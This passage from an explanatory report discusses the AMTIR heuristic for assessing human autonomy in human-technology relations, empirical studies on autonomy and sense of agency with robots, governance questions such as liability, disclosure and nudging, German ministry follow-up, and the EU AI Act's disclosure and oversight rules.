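The workshop was small, Gransche's own team ran it and selected its main results, and nobody measured effects on users. It provides fair evidence that some designers found the heuristic stimulating and that its wording was a problem, but no evidence that a system designed with the heuristic leaves people more autonomous.

### Why a system gets no autonomy score

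Gransche and Erdmann hold that nobody can assign a numerical autonomy value to a human-technology relation, though developers might want one to compare two products or set a minimum standard. They also warn against using the heuristic to measure how autonomous a person feels.

Part of their reason is that the answers depend on who gives them. A programmer and a pensioner know different things about the same app, and even people who accept the same definitions may disagree about how strong an effect is. Whether more of a dimension is better also depends on the system. A lot of staging suits Paro, but only a little suits the shopping assistant. Seeing every process might help a patient with a medical device but would spoil many games.

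Their objection to a single sustainability score also applies here. An app that hides its purposes but is easy to leave could get the same score as one that is open about its purposes but hard to leave, although the two need different remedies. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) divides robot autonomy alone into six forms, including operational, cognitive and physical autonomy.

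However, refusing a total score makes a redesign hard to evaluate, because without agreed measures for at least some of the dimensions, a developer cannot show that it has improved anything and a critic cannot easily refute a claim that it has.

### What experiments have measured

Psychologists and robotics researchers do take measurements, but mostly of people's experience. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 empirical studies published between 2011 and early 2024, selected from 728 records in five databases. Ten of the studies appeared in 2023.

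The studies fall into two groups that hardly refer to each other. Most of the studies on autonomy follow self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a basic psychological need that people satisfy when they act willingly and in line with who they are. Researchers usually measure this with questionnaires. In one study, people rated the statement "The service robot gives me various options and choices."

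The other group examines the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. Five studies measured it through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive the time between a voluntary action and its result as shorter than it is. A participant might press a key, hear a tone and estimate the interval between them. Researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

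Glawe and colleagues sorted the possible influences into five clusters: contact with robots, how robots communicate, how they adapt, how human they seem, and differences between users. They found no clear direction of effect in any cluster. In one study, industrial robots reduced workers' autonomy in repetitive tasks but were associated with more autonomy in social or computer-based work. In two experiments, people had a weaker sense of agency when they did a task with a robot than when they did it alone.

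Adaptation had mixed results too. Children with diabetes felt more autonomous playing an educational game with a robot that let them pause, responded to their mood and used situations from their own lives. In another study, offering choices alone made no noticeable difference. Among people who had worked with robots, help on request was associated with more autonomy than constant help or no help. These results fit the 2014 study's view that the balance between assistance and control differs from case to case, but that view is so general that they could hardly have contradicted it.

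An experiment with delivery robots is more informative. People's sense of agency rose when they could see the path the robot was about to take, but fell when they saw the path it predicted for them, because they felt pressure to follow it although nobody had told them to. The separate channel that Hubig wanted for coaction would therefore have to do more than display the system's expectations. People may also need a way to reject or correct those expectations.

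The questionnaires can miss influence that users don't notice, and the heuristic can help with this. A shopper who receives hidden advertising may sincerely report that the app gives him many choices, and someone in a mirror world might report the same. Both would score high because the deception worked. An examiner using the heuristic would ask whether the shopper's impression is correct. To learn how much the advertising changed what he bought, researchers would also have to compare his purchases with those of people using a version of the app without hidden advertising.

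Glawe and colleagues excluded digital assistants without a body from their review, so the findings may not apply to a shopping app. They did not formally assess the quality of the studies, some of which measured autonomy or agency with a single question. Their search also missed a Finnish study which found that workplaces without robots satisfied workers' psychological needs, including autonomy, more often than workplaces with them.

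The largest gap is in evidence about long-term effects and effects beyond the immediate use of a technology. Glawe and colleagues compared the studies using a framework of six areas in which technology can affect people's needs: adopting it, using its interface, doing a task with it, the wider behaviour it supports, life as a whole, and society. Nearly all the measurements concerned the interface or the task. For longer-term effects on people's lives, the review relies on two interview studies, one with dementia-care staff about robotic pets and one about companion robots for older adults. Some interviewees worried that people might become too attached to a robot, or that its help might make them lose abilities and grow more dependent. These were reflections and expectations, and nobody had measured whether anyone's abilities had declined.

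## What did the study ask of policymakers, and what became of it?

No user or developer can decide alone what people must be told about a system or who pays when it causes harm, so the heuristic has a version for governance. This account relies on that version as Gransche and Erdmann reprinted it in 2015, not on the recommendations in the 2014 report by Gransche and colleagues. The governance version consists of questions, and the authors often put the word "not" in brackets so that one question covers both whether users should know something and whether anyone may keep it from them.

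They use "governance" to mean the negotiation of rules, ideally among everyone who takes part in a human-technology relation or is affected by it. At the Karlsruhe workshop, a participant objected that users have very little influence and that government and lobbyists decide. An organiser replied that governance was not the same as government. That clarifies the term, but a ministry would still need to know who should negotiate and who makes the result binding. The organisers did not face this problem in the INNOLAB project, because they treated sustainability as an external norm that designers and users should serve.

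### Liability when nobody can trace the effects

One workshop participant asked who is liable for mould when a home is ventilated wrongly. Suppose a system has learned when to air a flat, the tenant sometimes opens a window herself, and mould grows. The cause could be her habits, the installer's settings, the manufacturer's software or all three. To get compensation, she would usually have to show who caused the damage, which she may be unable to do.

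The authors ask how to handle responsibility and liability in such cases, and suggest "Ermöglichungshaftung" (enabling liability) with a question mark. They do not define the term there. It seems to mean that someone would be liable for having made the harm possible, even if nobody could prove that a particular act of theirs caused it. This would fit Hubig's idea of technology as a medium that makes actions possible, and it would spare the tenant an investigation she cannot carry out. But many people make any given harm possible, including the landlord and the maker of the sensors, so lawmakers would have to decide whose contribution counts.

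The study also asks whether a user's liability should depend on whether she can recognise that she is in coaction with a system. For example, a tenant who believes she has set a fixed programme has little reason to watch for what the system has learned since.

Another question is whether people should be able to estimate a system's overall effects before anyone may use it. The study connects this with "evolutionary risks", a term from the sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Georg Krücken for risks that change the conditions in which they arise. For example, insurers can price the risk of mould if they have records from many similar flats, but those records lose their value if builders come to rely on automatic ventilation and design houses differently. Compensation then comes too late to prevent much, which is an argument for setting conditions in advance. However, a strict condition would exclude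 a lot, since the study's own example of technology whose effects are hard to estimate is learning algorithms.

Responsibility becomes even more diffuse when many people use one system. If a navigation service sends thousands of drivers through a village, each driver adds one car and none decided to fill the main street. The authors ask how to deal with this when the users are a mere aggregate, a group acting together or an organised body. The distinction matters in practice because a haulage company has an address and a management, while the drivers share only the service. The service's operator may be the only party that can see the whole effect, which is a reason to start there when assigning responsibility.

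### What people must be told, and how much they must understand

The authors ask whether people need a notice when they cannot perceive an interface, like the signs that announce video surveillance. They raise a similar question about people working unseen in a system. If designers may not pass off human work as the work of a machine, there might have to be a duty to point out "fellow humans in the system". Such a notice would protect both the user and the hidden worker. A woman who thinks only software reads her messages may write things she would never show a stranger, and may treat the person reading them like a machine.

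The authors contrast two cases of deception about what a product does. One is a feigned benefit, a fruit juice sold with the promise of better learning. The other is a smartphone with undisclosed functions, like the one with the torch app. A rule against false promises would not cover the phone, because nobody promised anything false about tracking, so the law would also need a duty to disclose.

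The study discusses how ignorant users may remain about a system's inner processes and adds in brackets, "MTR driving licences?" (MTR is the German abbreviation for human-technology relation). Its examples are synthetic-biology kits and genetic tests for consumers. The comparison with driving is strongest for the kits, since an ignorant user could endanger other people, but it is weak for most household technology. One participant said he did not want to know how his heating worked, only that it worked.

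Knowing how a system works is different from knowing what it does. The authors note that players of a learning game need to see the effects of their actions, even if explaining the software would only disturb them. A licence that tested whether people know what a system does would be easier to justify than one that tested whether they know how it works.

It could still shut out the older people whom the ministry's programme was meant to help. The ministry preferred to teach them to use technology. BMBF's *Technik zum Menschen bringen*, the record of a congress in Berlin in June 2015, describes two schemes the ministry had funded: older volunteers who introduced their contemporaries to technology, and municipal advice centres. Ursula Lehr, a former federal minister and the volunteers' patron, said that developers had to learn to make products that older people can handle easily, and that older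 people had to learn to use them.

### Protection from dependency

The study asks where users need protection from dependency, from systemic constraints and from domination by technical means. These problems call for different remedies. A driver who can no longer find her way without a device has lost a skill. Someone who could delete an app, but would then be unable to buy a train ticket, is under a constraint, however skilled she is. If her employer uses a system to set the pace of her work, the employer has power over her through the technology.

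Workshop participants talked mostly about lost skills. One worried about assistants that nobody really needs and that make people less competent, and another remarked that many people today cannot even sew on a button. At the Berlin congress, Tanja Schultz of the University of Bremen proposed that technology should suggest that people do certain things themselves more often.

Her proposal might preserve skills, but it would not help the woman without a train ticket, who needs another way to buy one. A designer at the workshop described a similar alternative that helps people without internet access keep in touch. They put letters in a box in their neighbourhood, the contents go online, and the replies come back on paper.

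### Steering people for the public good

Gransche and Erdmann think an assistant that helps people act sustainably can easily go from enabling a decision to prompting it, and from there to luring and conditioning people. Nudging means arranging a choice so that people tend towards one option while the others stay open. A heating app might simply show the user what a warmer room costs. It might also push her by starting every day at 19 degrees unless she changes it, hiding the warmer settings in a menu, or publishing her consumption for the neighbours to see.

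Workshop participants raised various objections to such steering. In one note, a designer wrote that assistants could make unsustainable decisions harder and marked this as a problem. Another participant said that users quickly feel patronised. A third imagined a phone company sending him messages about how many people had died because of his wasteful habits, and asked whether not wanting such messages made him cruel. The group also discussed public displays of how sustainably a person lives, which one organiser called a pillory and compared with the treatment of smokers.

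Gransche and Erdmann also worry more generally that whatever moves people towards sustainable action can move them towards other action too. A default setting that saves energy could later be changed to favour a particular supplier without the user noticing.

By contrast, one participant called for guidelines and laws on sustainable behaviour, and a note on the wall imagined a fully automated world that allowed only the sustainable option. Another participant's ideal was an invisible system that acts sustainably by itself after a single decision at purchase, as with a rail discount card. This avoids much of the complaint about nudging because the buyer knows what she has chosen, but she would learn little from using it.

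The hardest case is an assistant that promotes a community's goal without full disclosure, as with the shopping app. Gransche and Erdmann contrast this with the ban on conventional light bulbs, which took the choice away by law. A ban restricts people more than a nudge does, but they can see it and campaign against it, which they cannot do with steering they are not meant to notice. If governance is negotiation among those affected, as Gransche and Erdmann say, then people who agree to a goal have not thereby agreed to hidden means of reaching it.

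Participants at the Berlin congress discussed a similar conflict, over what developers should do when users want something that seems unsustainable or unjust. They suggested bringing the different opinions together and telling the users involved what happened to their proposals. This is slower than a nudge and may not persuade anyone, but it doesn't require keeping anyone uninformed.

### What the ministry did

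The ministry had begun to change its approach before the study existed. BMBF's January 2013 brochure *Von der Begleitforschung zur integrierten Forschung* ("From accompanying to integrated research") explains the change. In 2009 the ministry had selected 18 projects on assistance systems for older people, and it commissioned four studies to accompany them, on user involvement, law, markets and ethics. The ministry concluded that projects should address such questions as early as possible. Under its new programme on human-technology interaction, these questions were to inform funding plans, project selection and the projects themselves. The 2014 study was a preliminary project in that programme, so it was more a result of the change than a cause.

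The accompanying study on ethics had already produced a competing instrument, MEESTAR, a model for the ethical evaluation of assistance systems. A team led by Arne Manzeschke in Munich developed it, along with 15 ethical guidelines. Several care projects tried the model in late 2012 and found a neutral moderator helpful. At the 2015 congress, Simone Rosseau of the Charité hospital in Berlin reported that MEESTAR had helped her team rethink parts of a project on patients who need ventilators at home. Participants in the discussion also noted that the model suits small projects only to a limited extent. The AMTIR heuristic had had its workshop in Karlsruhe just three days before the congress opened.

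The congress included a panel called "Autonomy and control: how much may technology do, how much must it do?" The ministry's account mentions neither the 2014 study nor its authors. The panellists, including a BMW manager, a data-protection official and Constanze Kurz of the Chaos Computer Club, talked mainly about automated cars and data security. Kurz argued that people can give a system rules but cannot program a normative ethics into it. The ministry summarized the main challenge as reaching a social consensus on a new relationship between autonomy and control, so that people would not be subject to someone else's ethical direction.

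That sounds much like the study. So does a remark that Michael Decker, a technology-assessment researcher in Karlsruhe, made in the ethics session. He said that people must keep the power to set ends when they work with robots, and that designers should respect this when they decide who or what makes the final decision. But he derived this from the ban on treating people merely as instruments, a Kantian idea much older than either the study or the congress, so the similar vocabulary is poor evidence of influence.

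The ministry's own INNOLAB project is the clearest documented use of the study outside the original project, though the evidence consists of plans that Gransche himself was helping to pursue. He and Erdmann planned to introduce the heuristic into three practical projects on living, shopping and mobility and later assess how people there had received it. They left open whether the results would feed into the project's recommendations for action. They also suggested distributing an adapted version of the heuristic through networks such as the alliance of German designers.

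After the study, TU Darmstadt set up a project line on coaction and mirror worlds, and Hubig and Gransche continued to develop its levels of autonomy. This shows that the concepts remained useful to people who had worked on them, but not that they changed a law or a funding rule.

### A comparison with the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains rules on two of the problems the authors raised, disclosure and human control. Many people were discussing both by then, so the overlap does not show that the Act's drafters knew the study.

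The act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The study's question about fellow humans in the system concerns the reverse case, in which someone thinks she is writing to a program but a worker types the answers. The rule does not cover this. The act comes closer to the study's question about hidden interfaces by requiring organisations to inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, with exceptions for law enforcement. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026.

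The rules on human oversight cover only systems the act classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring. The act originally set the same date for most of these systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules to no later than December 2027 for uses listed in the act and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. So in December 2026, only the disclosure duties can safely be considered in force.

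Under the oversight rules, providers must build high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard their results and stop them. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is one answer to the study's question about who may move the WEE boundary, and it resembles the study's idea of a licence, except that the training is for the overseer. The overseer usually works for the organisation. A job applicant rejected by a hiring system cannot stop it or move the boundary, although under the study's view of governance she should be among those who help negotiate where the boundary lies.
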